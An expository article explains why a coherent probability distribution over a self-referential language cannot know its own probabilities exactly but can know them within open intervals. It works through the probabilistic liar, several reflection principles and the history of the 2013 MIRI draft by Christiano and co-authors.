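# Why a probability distribution cannot know its own probabilities exactly but can know them within open intervals

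## What does it mean for a distribution to assign probabilities to its own probabilities?

Probability theory usually assigns numbers to events, such as a coin landing heads, but it can also assign them to sentences. A formal language has an exact grammar, and each of its sentences is a finite string of symbols. A probability distribution over these sentences is a function that gives each one a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainty that the sentence holds and 0 means certainty that it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) lists De Morgan and Boole in the nineteenth century, and Ramsey, de Finetti and Carnap in the twentieth, among those who tied probability closely to logic.

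If the language can mention the distribution itself, some sentences are about the probabilities of other sentences, or about their own, and the distribution must assign probabilities to these too. To know its own probabilities exactly, a distribution that gives a sentence probability 0.7 would have to be certain that the sentence has probability 0.7. No distribution that respects logic can do this for every sentence. In a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a distribution can come very close to this. It can be certain that the probability lies strictly between 0.69 and 0.71, strictly between 0.6999 and 0.7001, and within ever narrower intervals around 0.7, as long as it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

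Words like "know" and "certain" are shorthand here. A distribution is a mathematical function, and it is "certain" of a sentence when it assigns that sentence probability 1.

### The language, the theory and the codes

The language L has the logical words (not, and, or, if, every, some), symbols for arithmetic, and a name for every rational number (fraction). Greek letters such as φ and ψ stand for arbitrary sentences of L. The theory T consists of a set of axioms in L and the ordinary rules of inference. T proves φ if φ can be derived from the axioms by these rules, and T refutes φ if it proves "not φ". T must be consistent, meaning that it never both proves and refutes the same sentence.

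T must also be strong enough for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines this as containing, or being able to interpret, Robinson arithmetic, whose seven axioms govern zero, the successor of a number, addition and multiplication. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, adds mathematical induction. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is much stronger, and *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a reader's guide to the draft, uses it as the example of T. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent theory this strong leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted, provided that a machine can recognise its axioms. A distribution can therefore be uncertain about those sentences even if it assigns probability 1 to all of T.

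Sentences of arithmetic are about numbers, so Gödel made it possible for them to refer to other sentences by giving each sentence its own number, called its code. One scheme assigns a number to each symbol, then uses the numbers of a sentence's symbols, in order, as exponents of successive primes. If the symbol 0 has number 1 and the symbol = has number 2, the sentence 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the sentence. The choice of scheme hardly matters as long as coding and decoding are mechanical, because arithmetic can then express facts about strings of symbols as facts about numbers. The quoted form 'φ' denotes the code of φ, so '0 = 0' is the number 90 under this scheme.

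We add one function symbol, P, to L and call the larger language L'. P takes a number and yields a number, and we intend P('φ') to mean "the probability of φ". So "P('0 = 0') > 1/2" is a sentence of L'. This sentence also has a code, so P applies to it too, and sentences can be nested this way to any depth. The axioms of T are all in L, so none of them contains P, and they do not yet give P its intended meaning.

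### Distributions that respect logic

The distribution itself is ℙ, the function that assigns a number to each sentence of L'. To count as a probability distribution, such a function must be coherent. Coherence rules out, for example, assigning 1 to a contradiction, or 0.9 to both a sentence and its negation.

It uses the notion of a complete consistent theory, which is a consistent set that contains, for every sentence of L', either that sentence or its negation. One can picture it as a full account of one way things might be, as far as L' can describe them. Let μ be a probability measure over these theories, which spreads a total weight of 1 among them. (The spread may be so smooth that no single theory has any weight by itself.) Then ℙ is coherent if, for some such μ,

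ℙ(φ) = μ({S : S is a complete consistent theory that contains φ}).

The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it. From here on, μ gives weight only to theories that contain T.

Suppose, for example, that T is Peano arithmetic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove the arithmetic sentence that expresses its own consistency, and T does not refute that sentence either. If the theories that contain the consistency sentence have total weight 0.6 and those that contain its negation have total weight 0.4, then ℙ assigns the sentence probability 0.6. ℙ assigns probability 1 to 2 + 2 = 4, because every theory with positive weight contains it.

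The draft instead defined coherence with a measure over models. A model of a theory is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's sentences are true. Every consistent theory has a model, so the two definitions are equivalent. Theories are a little safer to work with because, as a commenter on the *Walkthrough* pointed out, the models of a language are often too numerous to form a set.

In practice one rarely needs μ and can work with three rules:

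1. If T proves φ, then ℙ(φ) = 1.
2. If T refutes φ, then ℙ(φ) = 0.
3. ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ).

All three follow from the definition. For the third, the theories that contain φ divide into those that also contain ψ and those that contain its negation, and the weights of the two groups sum to the probability of φ. Any two sentences that T proves equivalent also have equal probabilities, because the same theories contain both. Arguments about self-reference often use this fact.

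It is less obvious whether one can go from the rules back to a measure. Readers of the *Walkthrough* could not derive even ℙ(φ and ψ) = ℙ(ψ and φ) from the draft's three rules, and concluded that equal probability for equivalent sentences needs its own rule. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) lists such a rule. Adding it makes the second rule redundant. If φ is a contradiction, then "φ and φ" and "φ and not φ" are both equivalent to φ, so the third rule, with φ in place of ψ, gives ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ) + ℙ(φ), and ℙ(φ) must be 0.

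If ℙ satisfies all the rules and its values lie between 0 and 1, one can build the measure by a random process. The process starts with T and goes through a list of all the sentences of L'. Whenever the theory built so far leaves the next sentence undecided, the process adds either that sentence or its negation, with the probabilities that ℙ assigns to them conditional on everything added before. The result is a complete, consistent theory. The conditional probability of a given sentence φ may rise or fall at each random step, but its average stays at ℙ(φ), and it is either 1 or 0 once the process has dealt with φ. So the finished theory contains φ with probability exactly ℙ(φ). Yuan somewhat tentatively credits the logician Haim Gaifman with the theorem that coherent distributions and measures correspond in this way.

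Coherence is a severe idealisation. A person asked for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π would sensibly give each digit a probability of about 1/10. But arithmetic settles which digit it is, so a coherent ℙ that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of Peano arithmetic also assigns probability 1 to the correct digit. Yuan calls such distributions logically omniscient. Any failure of self-knowledge in a coherent distribution therefore cannot come from a shortage of time or computing power.

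### The function ℙ and the symbol P

The subject depends on distinguishing ℙ from P, which are easy to confuse. ℙ(φ) is a number, and its value is a fact about ℙ, described from outside the language. P('φ') is an expression inside the language, and the complete theories that make up μ may assign it different values. It behaves much like a random variable, and the question is how its possible values relate to the fixed number ℙ(φ).

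Coherence alone does not make them agree. The *Walkthrough* mentions the possibility of a coherent distribution with ℙ(φ) = 1 and ℙ(P('φ') = 1) = 0, and one is easy to construct. Let φ be 0 = 0. Take any model of T, and interpret P in it as the function that returns 0 whatever the input. The axioms of T remain true, since none of them contains P. Now collect every sentence of L' that is true in this structure. The collection is a complete consistent theory; it contains T and 0 = 0, and it also contains P('0 = 0') = 0. Let μ put all its weight there. Then

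ℙ(0 = 0) = 1, but ℙ(P('0 = 0') = 0) = 1.

This distribution is certain that 0 = 0 and equally certain that the probability of 0 = 0 is zero. It breaks none of the rules, which govern how the probabilities of logically related sentences fit together. T does not require the symbol P to represent probability, so in T the sentence 0 = 0 has no logical relation to any claim about the value of P at 90.

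We can also make ℙ uncertain about its own probabilities by building a second structure on the same model, in which P always returns 1, and giving each of the two resulting theories weight 1/2. ℙ(0 = 0) is still exactly 1, but ℙ now assigns probability 1/2 to the sentence P('0 = 0') = 1 and 1/2 to P('0 = 0') = 0, so the uncertainty is only in what ℙ assigns to sentences about the probability of 0 = 0.

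If P is to deserve its intended reading, then, ℙ has to satisfy some further demand that ties the symbol to the function. The literature on this problem calls such demands reflection principles. (Bas van Fraassen's "reflection principle" in epistemology, which ties a person's present credences to the credences she expects to have in future, is a different principle.)

### How a sentence comes to be about itself

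Whether a given demand is possible depends on the most awkward sentences in L', and those are the sentences that concern their own probability. Ordinary language makes self-reference with the word "this". L' has no such word, but the diagonal lemma supplies a substitute: for any formula A(x) with one free variable x, there is a sentence D such that T proves

D if and only if A('D').

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* works by substitution. Replacing x in a formula with a numeral is a mechanical operation on strings, so it corresponds to an operation on their codes that arithmetic can describe. Let sub(n, m) be the code of the result of replacing x with the numeral for m in the formula with code n. Let B(x) be the formula A(sub(x, x)), and let k be its code. Replacing x in B(x) with the numeral for k gives the sentence A(sub(k,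 k)), which we call D. By definition, sub(k, k) is the code of the result of this same replacement, so it is the code of D. T can prove this equality, so T proves that D holds if and only if A('D') does.

For example, if A(x) is "x is even", the lemma yields a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that its own code is even. Whether the sentence is true depends on the coding scheme, and T can prove or refute it, so there is no paradox. A(x) may also contain P, even though the axioms of T do not, because the calculation in the proof involves only the codes. If A(x) is "P(x) is below p", for a fixed rational number p, the lemma yields the probabilistic liar, a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below p.

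That sentence is a probabilistic version of the liar sentence, which Alfred Tarski used to prove a theorem he published in 1933. Suppose that a language had a truth predicate True, for which T proved "φ if and only if True('φ')" for every sentence φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to "not True(x)" gives a sentence λ for which T proves "λ if and only if not True('λ')". T therefore proves that True('λ') holds exactly when it does not, so T is inconsistent. Hence no consistent theory of this strength can have such a predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that truth and falsity can be treated as the probabilities 1 and 0. If μ puts all its weight on one complete theory, ℙ takes only these two values. If P also matched ℙ exactly, "P('φ') = 1" would be a truth predicate for that theory, which Tarski's argument rules out. A distribution that also takes values between 0 and 1 is less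 constrained, and the 2013 draft was written in the hope that this might be enough to avoid the contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, which announced the draft, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

### Löb's theorem and the workshop of November 2012

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, first became interested in the question more because of provability than truth. Unlike truth, provability in T can be defined in arithmetic. But by Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ, so T can never establish in general that what it proves is true.

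In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the forum post that presented the draft, Yudkowsky explained why this bothered the group. A program that acts only on what it can prove would have to prove that a successor's proofs are reliable before replacing itself with that successor. It can do this only if the successor uses a weaker system than its own, so in the most obvious design each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Christiano thought that a system that cannot contain its own truth predicate might still contain a probability function that is right, or nearly right, about itself, and might therefore be able to trust its own reasoning.

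He brought the idea to a workshop that, according to MIRI (2013), ran from 11 to 18 November 2012 and had only four participants, all of whom later wrote the draft. By Yudkowsky's account, they spent most of the workshop proving that one version of Christiano's idea after another could not work, and did not find one that looked as if it might work until the day after they were due to finish. The draft followed in March 2013, and *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (MIRI, 2013) records a talk Christiano gave on the work at Harvard that October. It is unclear how far the result serves its original purpose. Before the draft appeared, MIRI wrote that a similar approach might get around Löb's theorem but that nobody had yet explored this, and Yudkowsky warned readers that the obstacle to self-modifying programs was still there.

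## Why can no coherent distribution know its own probabilities exactly?

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky introduced the difficulty using the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." It is true if you assign it 29%, and false if you assign it 30% or 80%.

A coherent distribution can assign 29% to something that turns out to be true, as people often do. The problem arises when you also know which number you assigned. If you know that you assigned 29%, you can see that the sentence is true, so you ought to assign it 100%. But if you know that you assigned 100%, you can see that it is false, so you ought to assign it 0%, which leads back to 100% by the same reasoning. Any probability below 30% leads to 100%, and any other probability leads to 0%, so there is no probability you can consistently assign while knowing that you assigned it.

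To derive a contradiction from a probabilistic version of the liar paradox, one needs a premise about what the distribution knows of itself, which is easy to leave out. *Self-referential probability theory*, a post to an online discussion group, describes an earlier published argument by the same person that probabilities run into a version of the liar paradox. Another member of the group, Matthias Heger, found that the argument was flawed because one cannot infer from a sentence's truth that its probability is 1, or from its falsity that its probability is 0. Without that inference, the most obvious translation of the liar paradox into probabilities does not produce a contradiction.

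### The liar against exact-value reflection

Let p be a rational number above 0 and at most 1. Let G be the probabilistic liar with threshold p, so that T proves

G if and only if P('G') < p.

The missing premise is exact-value reflection, the condition that for every sentence φ of L', if ℙ(φ) = q, then ℙ(P('φ') = q) = 1.

Exact-value reflection needs a small amendment, because q may be irrational and L' has names only for rational numbers. The same situation arises in the language of Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015), where a sentence can have probability √2/2 even though no term stands for that number. If exact-value reflection covered only rational values, the argument below might fail for a liar sentence with an irrational probability. So for irrational q we require ℙ to assign probability 1 to every correct rational bound, that is, to each statement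 that P('φ') is above a rational number below q or below a rational number above q.

Now suppose that a coherent ℙ satisfies exact-value reflection. ℙ(G) is either below p or not, and both cases fail.

| Step | If ℙ(G) is below p | If ℙ(G) is p or more | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ℙ(G) = q, where q < p | ℙ(G) = q, where q ≥ p | ℙ gives G a single exact value |
| 2 | ℙ(P('G') = q) = 1 | ℙ(P('G') = q) = 1 | Exact-value reflection |
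| 3 | ℙ(P('G') < p) = 1 | ℙ(P('G') < p) = 0 | Coherence, since T proves which of q and p is larger |
| 4 | ℙ(G) = 1 | ℙ(G) = 0 | The diagonal lemma, and coherence again: equivalent sentences have equal probabilities |
| 5 | Contradiction, since q < p ≤ 1 | Contradiction, since q ≥ p > 0 | The choice of p |

If q is irrational, it cannot equal p, so one of the rational bounds puts P('G') on the correct side of p. That bound replaces step 2, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

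The last row shows why the argument needs 0 < p ≤ 1. If p = 0, G is equivalent to the claim that its own probability is negative. ℙ can then assign probability 0 to G and probability 1 to the statement that ℙ(G) = 0, and G is in fact false. If p > 1, ℙ can assign probability 1 both to G and to the statement that ℙ(G) = 1. For every p in the required range, the two cases leave no possible value for ℙ(G).

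The argument also needs much less than exact knowledge. Steps 3 to 5 require only that ℙ is certain whether the probability of G is below p or at least p. So a distribution that knew only whether each of its probabilities was below 1/2 would fail in the same way. Campbell-Moore uses this liar with threshold 1/2 to rule out a similar kind of self-knowledge. Her introspection principle requires that if the probability of φ is at least α, then it is certain that the probability of φ is at least α. The matching negative principle requires that if the probability of φ is not at least α, then it is certain that it is not. She notes that nothing that obeys the axioms of probability can satisfy both.

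### The liar against two-way reflection

A natural way to relax the demand is to stop mentioning exact values and mention only ranges, which the language can always name. Two-way reflection demands that for every sentence φ of L' and all rational numbers a and b,

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

From left to right, if an open interval (a, b), meaning the numbers strictly between a and b, contains the true probability, ℙ must be certain that it does. From right to left, ℙ can be certain that an open interval contains the true probability only if it does.

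Exact-value reflection implies two-way reflection, at least for a coherent ℙ. If ℙ is certain that P('φ') is exactly q, it is certain of the intervals that contain q and of no others. So two-way reflection asks for no more than exact-value reflection does, and one might hope that it asks for less in the way that matters. It still fails, as the *Walkthrough* shows with the liar whose threshold is 1. In brief,

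ℙ(G) < 1 if and only if ℙ(P('G') < 1) = 1 if and only if ℙ(G) = 1.

The first equivalence comes from two-way reflection and the second from the equivalence of G with "P('G') < 1". Together they imply that ℙ(G) is below 1 if and only if it equals 1, which is impossible.

The chain skips a detail. Two-way reflection is about intervals with two ends, and "below 1" has only one. We can take −1 as the other end, because no probability is that low. In full, the argument has two parts:

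1. Suppose ℙ(G) is below 1. Then it lies in (−1, 1), so by the left-to-right half ℙ is certain that P('G') lies in (−1, 1), and in particular that P('G') < 1. Since that sentence is equivalent to G, ℙ(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So ℙ(G) = 1, and ℙ is certain that P('G') < 1. It is also certain that P('G') > −1, by the left-to-right half applied to the interval (−1, 2). Hence ℙ is certain that P('G') lies in (−1, 1), and by the right-to-left half ℙ(G) is below 1. This contradicts ℙ(G) = 1.

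The contradiction requires both halves of the demand. The left-to-right half forces ℙ(G) to be 1, which is not yet a contradiction. The right-to-left half completes it by forbidding ℙ from assigning probability 1 to an interval that misses the true value, even by a single point.

### Why the threshold has to be 1

A liar sentence with any threshold p above 0 and up to 1 refutes exact-value reflection, but if p is below 1, it does not refute two-way reflection.

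Take p = 0.3. If ℙ(G) were below 0.3, the left-to-right half would make ℙ certain that P('G') < 0.3, so ℙ(G) would have to be 1. If ℙ(G) were above 0.3, ℙ would be certain that P('G') > 0.3, so ℙ(G) would have to be 0. Both cases contradict their assumptions, which leaves ℙ(G) = 0.3.

Since 0.3 is not in the interval (−1, 0.3), the right-to-left half requires ℙ to assign probability less than 1 to the claim that P('G') lies there. It does, because the claim that P('G') is below 0.3 is equivalent to G and so has probability 0.3. The claim that P('G') is above 0.3 must also have probability less than 1, and its probability is at most 0.7. ℙ(G) = 0.3 therefore satisfies both halves of the demand for G.

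Two-way reflection requires only that ℙ(P('G') < p) ≠ 1. Exact-value reflection makes ℙ assign probability 1 to P('G') = p, so it requires the stronger condition ℙ(P('G') < p) = 0, which does not follow from the first.

After its correct argument with threshold 1, the *Walkthrough* considers the liar for any p above 0 and up to 1. It claims that, under two-way reflection, ℙ(G) = p would imply ℙ(P('G') < p) = 0, and hence ℙ(G) = 0. That step is valid for exact-value reflection but not for the two-way version. The conclusion that no coherent distribution satisfies two-way reflection still holds, because the demand applies to all sentences and the liar with threshold 1 is enough to refute it.

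A threshold of 1 is special because probability 1 is certainty. The left-to-right half of reflection forces the probability of the liar sentence G to equal its threshold. If the threshold is 1, ℙ assigns probability 1 to G, and therefore also to the claim that P('G') is below 1. If the threshold is 0.3, ℙ assigns only probability 0.3 to the claim that P('G') is below 0.3, which two-way reflection permits.

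The argument also works with a sentence about probability 0. Let H be a sentence that T proves equivalent to "P('H') is 0 or less". If ℙ(H) were above 0, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P('H') > 0, which is equivalent to H being false, so ℙ(H) would be 0. So ℙ(H) must be 0, and ℙ must assign probability 1 to P('H') > 0. But by the right-to-left half, ℙ(H) would then have to be above 0, which is a contradiction.

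### The correction to the first draft

The draft MIRI put online on 22 March 2013 did not get this argument quite right. Two readers raised separate objections in the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

One reader noticed that, to derive the contradiction, the draft applied the principle to the statement that the probability of G is below 1, although the principle covered only statements that a sentence has an exact probability, of the form ℙ(φ) = p. We can fix this by first naming the exact value of ℙ(G), whatever it is, and then comparing it with 1, as in the table above. The *Walkthrough* avoids the problem by applying two-way reflection, whose intervals can express "below 1", to the same liar sentence. Christiano replied that he had posted an edited version in response to some of the reader's points.

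The other objection was that the principle, as first stated, applied only to sentences of L, the language without the symbol P. G contains P and may therefore belong only to L', so the principle need not apply to it. The authors accepted this immediately and promised a new version.

A coherent distribution *can* know the exact probability of every sentence of L. Take any model of T, and let P return 1 at the code of each sentence of L that is true in the model and 0 at every other number. Let μ put all its weight on the set of L' sentences true in the resulting structure. If a sentence φ of L is true in the model, then ℙ(φ) = 1 and ℙ(P('φ') = 1) = 1. If φ is false, then ℙ(φ) = 0 and ℙ(P('φ') = 0) = 1. Exact-value reflection therefore holds for every sentence of L.

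ℙ is wrong about its own probability for the liar sentence G. The G built by the diagonal lemma contains P, so its code is not the code of a sentence of L, and P returns 0 for it. Since 0 is below the threshold, G is true in the structure. Hence ℙ(G) = 1, while ℙ is certain that P('G') = 0. The argument can refute only a requirement that covers sentences containing P, and those are also the sentences that make self-knowledge more than knowledge of arithmetic.

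### What each premise contributes

The refutation of exact-value reflection uses the diagonal lemma and assumes that ℙ is coherent, assigns G a single exact value, and is certain of that value.

If ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('G') = q, coherence requires it to assign 0 or 1 to P('G') < p, and therefore the same value to G. A function that ignored logic could assign 0.3 to G, 1 to "P('G') = 0.3" and 0 to "P('G') < 0.3", even though T proves the last sentence equivalent to G. It would know the probability of G exactly, but it would not be a probability distribution in any useful sense. Campbell-Moore reports that the philosopher Caie used the same conflict in 2013 in a prima facie argument against the view that rational degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability.

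The diagonal lemma supplies G, but people can also produce similar sentences by accident in ordinary speech. Campbell-Moore imagines a candidate named Smith who says during a campaign that he does not have high credence in anything the future Prime Minister says that day. Smith does not know that he will win the election, which makes his remark partly about his credence in that very remark.

One of the table's two columns must apply because G has a single exact probability, which is either below p or not. In Campbell-Moore's own theory, some sentences have only a range of probabilities. If G had the range from 0.2 to 0.4 and the threshold were 0.3, neither column would apply.

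Certainty lets us infer from a fact about ℙ that ℙ assigns probability 1 to the sentence stating that fact. The argument Heger criticised lacked this inference. The proof needs it both when ℙ(G) < p and when ℙ(G) ≥ p, because ℙ must be certain of whichever inequality holds.

Either requirement is easy to satisfy alone. Suppose ℙ puts all its weight on a theory in which P always returns 1. Then ℙ is certain that every sentence has probability 1, so whenever a sentence has probability at least p, ℙ is certain that it does. If P always returns 0 instead, then whenever a sentence has probability below p, ℙ is certain that it does. Each distribution satisfies one requirement by placing every sentence on the same side of p, so it fails the other. The liar sentence rules out only distributions that satisfy both.

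The situation changes if self-knowledge becomes an axiom that the distribution itself must be certain of. In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) study a formal theory with a rule that whenever it proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has probability 1. They then add an axiom that, for every sentence φ, if φ has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that φ has probability 1. The resulting theory is inconsistent, even though the axiom does not cover sentences with probability below 1.

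The proof uses a sentence λ equivalent to the claim that λ does not have probability 1. Suppose that λ has probability 1. By the new axiom, it is certain that λ has probability 1, and hence certain that λ is false. So λ has probability 0, which contradicts the supposition. The theory therefore proves that λ does not have probability 1. Since this is equivalent to λ, the theory also proves λ and, by the rule, that λ has probability 1.

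The last step applies the rule to a conclusion that depends on the new axiom, so it treats the axiom as certain too. Cieśliński and his co-authors point out that their proof therefore does not rule out a model in which every instance of the axiom happens to be true. They also show that their theory becomes inconsistent when the corresponding principle for probabilities below 1 is added as an axiom. This principle says that if a probability is below 1, then it is certain that it is below 1.

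## What does open-interval reflection require, and where does the contradiction stop?

Two-way reflection consists of two demands, and the liar with threshold 1 produces a contradiction only when both are in force. Christiano and his co-authors kept the left-to-right half and dropped the other. What remains is open-interval reflection. For every sentence φ of L' and all rational numbers a and b,

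if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

We call a coherent distribution reflective if it satisfies this condition for every sentence of L'. The draft proves that reflective distributions exist, using a fixed-point theorem.

### What the quantifiers cover

The principle applies to every sentence φ of L', including the liar and all other sentences that contain P. The endpoints a and b can be any rationals, including those outside [0, 1]. If they had to lie in [0, 1], the open interval between them would never contain 0 or 1, so the principle would not apply to sentences to which ℙ assigns probability 0 or 1. ℙ could then assign probability 1 to 0 = 0 and also to the sentence P('0 = 0') = 0. With 2 allowed as an upper endpoint, the interval (0.999, 2) contains 1, so ℙ must assign probability 1 to P('0 = 0') > 0.999.

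The endpoints outside [0, 1] also bound the values of P. T has no axioms about P, so P('φ') = 50 is consistent with T. But every probability lies in (−0.001, 1.001), so a reflective ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies there too.

Irrational probabilities need no amendment here. If ℙ(φ) = √2/2, the principle already makes ℙ certain of every rational bound on either side.

The principle is not itself a sentence of L', because its first half is a fact about ℙ and its second half is about the probability ℙ assigns to a sentence of L'. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, calls it the "outer" reflection principle for this reason. The principle requires ℙ to assign probability 1 to infinitely many sentences, one for each φ and each open interval containing ℙ(φ). Changing ℙ changes which sentences these are.

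Maurmann (2014), in *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic*, splits the principle into two parts with one bound each, which are often easier to use:

1. If ℙ(φ) > a, then ℙ(P('φ') > a) = 1.
2. If ℙ(φ) < a, then ℙ(P('φ') < a) = 1.

The first part follows from the interval version with the interval (a, 2), and the second with (−1, a). If a ≥ 2 in the first case or a ≤ −1 in the second, a more distant endpoint works. Conversely, if ℙ assigns probability 1 to P('φ') > a and to P('φ') < b, coherence requires it to assign probability 1 to their conjunction. Maurmann lets a range only over the rationals in [0, 1], so if ℙ(φ) = 0, the first part never applies and P('φ') could be negative. Letting a be any rational number rules this out.

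### The liar's probability equals its threshold

Let G again be the probabilistic liar with threshold p, where 0 < p ≤ 1. The left-to-right half alone forced the liar with threshold 0.3 to have probability 0.3, and the same argument gives ℙ(G) = p for every such threshold and every reflective ℙ. If ℙ(G) were below p, ℙ would have to assign G probability 1, and if it were above p, ℙ would have to assign G probability 0. Maurmann describes p as the only stable value, with lower values driven up to 1 and higher ones down to 0. The movement is figurative, because ℙ is a fixed function, but the description fairly conveys why the other values are excluded.

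A reflective distribution must assign intermediate probabilities. For every rational p above 0 and up to 1, there is a liar with threshold p, and ℙ must assign it probability exactly p. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a reader guessed that a distribution with only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy the draft's theorem trivially. That was correct for the misprinted version, which covered only sentences of L. But as a reply explained, once the principle covers L', the liar with threshold 0.5 rules out such a distribution. So ℙ cannot simply be a truth predicate. The excerpt of the draft that MIRI published presents this as little sacrifice, since people must treat most meaningful assertions probabilistically anyway.

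### The step that no longer follows

Under open-interval reflection, the refutation of exact-value reflection fails only when ℙ(G) is exactly p. In that case, exact-value reflection required ℙ to assign probability 1 to P('G') = p, and therefore probability 0 to P('G') < p and so to G. Open-interval reflection requires only that ℙ assign probability 1 to a < P('G') < b for all rational a below p and b above p. Each of these intervals contains numbers below p, so none of them implies that P('G') is not below p, and it no longer follows that G has probability 0. The *Walkthrough* locates the failure at the same step.

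G is equivalent to "P('G') < p", so the two sentences must have the same probability. Since ℙ(G) = p, the probability of "P('G') < p" is also p, which creates no contradiction.

Open-interval reflection requires ℙ to be certain whether a sentence's probability is above or below any given threshold, except a threshold equal to that probability. If ℙ(φ) = 0.3, ℙ must be certain that P('φ') is above 0.29 and below 0.31, but the principle does not require it to be certain whether P('φ') is below 0.3. This exception makes little difference for most sentences, but it prevents the liar from producing a contradiction, because the liar's probability always equals its own threshold.

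### The liar with threshold 0.3

With p = 0.3, the probabilities are as follows.

| Sentence | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.3 | The argument above |
| P('G') lies in (0.2999, 0.3001) | 1 | Open-interval reflection, since the interval contains 0.3 |
| P('G') < 0.3 | 0.3 | T proves it equivalent to G |
| P('G') ≥ 0.3 | 0.7 | It is the negation of the previous sentence |
| 0.2999 < P('G') < 0.3 | 0.3 | ℙ is certain of the lower bound, which therefore takes nothing away |
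| 0.3 ≤ P('G') < 0.3001 | 0.7 | ℙ is certain of the upper bound |
| P('G') < 0.2999 | 0 | ℙ is certain of the opposite |

The entries in the table do not conflict. ℙ assigns G probability 0.3. It also assigns probability 1 to ℙ(G) being very close to 0.3, and probability 0.3 to ℙ(G) being slightly below 0.3, which is the only case in which G holds.

The probability stays at 0.3 however much we narrow the interval. For example, the sentence "0.299999999 < P('G') < 0.3" also has probability 0.3. The shortfall below 0.3 that has positive probability under ℙ is therefore smaller than every positive ordinary fraction, which makes it an infinitesimal.

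Yudkowsky gave the same answer informally in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. In his example, a statement has probability 30%, and the distribution assigns about a 30% chance to that probability being a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance to its being a tiny bit over. The calculation supports a slightly weaker claim, that the 70% covers both exactly 0.3 and values a tiny bit over. It does not determine how the 70% is divided between them.

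A commenter on the post described the puzzle to a friend studying physics, who suggested that the answer ought to be like a delta function around 30%. A delta function is an idealised spike with all its weight at a single point. Taken literally, a spike at exactly 0.3 would be exact self-knowledge, which the liar sentence rules out. The suggestion works if 30% of the spike's weight sits just below 0.3, too close for any rational interval to separate it from 0.3.

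### From beliefs about P to facts about ℙ

So far the principle has led from facts about ℙ to what ℙ is certain of. One would also like to go the other way and conclude something about ℙ from what it believes about itself. The right-to-left half of two-way reflection did this, and that half is gone. But a version of it with closed intervals, which include their endpoints, follows from open-interval reflection. For every sentence φ of L' and all rational a and b,

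if ℙ(a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

To prove it, suppose that ℙ(φ) is not in [a, b]. Then it is either below a or above b.

- If ℙ(φ) < a, ℙ is certain that P('φ') < a, and so it assigns probability 0 to the claim that P('φ') lies in [a, b].
- If ℙ(φ) > b, ℙ is certain that P('φ') > b, and again the claim has probability 0.

So if the claim has any positive probability, ℙ(φ) must lie in [a, b].

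The *Walkthrough* gives essentially this argument, although its conclusion has the symbol P('φ') where the argument requires the function ℙ(φ). Several readers of the draft found the derivation hard to follow at first because the literal contrapositive of the principle for (a, b) is about values outside the interval. The contrapositive is that if ℙ gives positive probability to "P('φ') is at most a or at least b", then ℙ(φ) is at most a or at least b. To reach a statement about values inside a closed interval, one has to apply the principle separately on each side of it.

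The contrapositives are simpler with single bounds. If ℙ(P('φ') ≥ a) > 0, then ℙ(φ) ≥ a, and if ℙ(P('φ') ≤ a) > 0, then ℙ(φ) ≤ a. Because a statement is equivalent to its contrapositive, these two conditions together are equivalent to open-interval reflection.

The condition "greater than 0" is surprisingly weak, and one participant in the thread found it the strangest part of the result. If ℙ assigns probability one in a million to the sentence "P('φ') ≥ 0.9", then ℙ(φ) is at least 0.9. By contrast, a person who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that they are at least 90% confident of something is almost certainly less confident than that.

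A reflective distribution is certain of its own probabilities to within any positive margin. If ℙ(φ) is 0.7, for example, ℙ assigns probability 0 to any claim that P('φ') is at least 0.71 or at most 0.69, and the same holds for smaller margins. A claim about P('φ') can therefore have positive probability only if it is true of ℙ or wrong by less than every positive margin. If a claim of the form "P('φ') ≥ a" is false of ℙ, then ℙ(φ) is strictly less than a. Both are real numbers, so the claim is wrong by a positive margin and gets probability 0.

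ℙ therefore cannot split its probability between two different values for the probability of a sentence. The distribution that assigned probability 1/2 to P('0 = 0') = 0 and 1/2 to P('0 = 0') = 1 is coherent but not reflective. The closed-interval principle, applied with a = b = 0 and then with a = b = 1, would require ℙ(0 = 0) to equal both 0 and 1.

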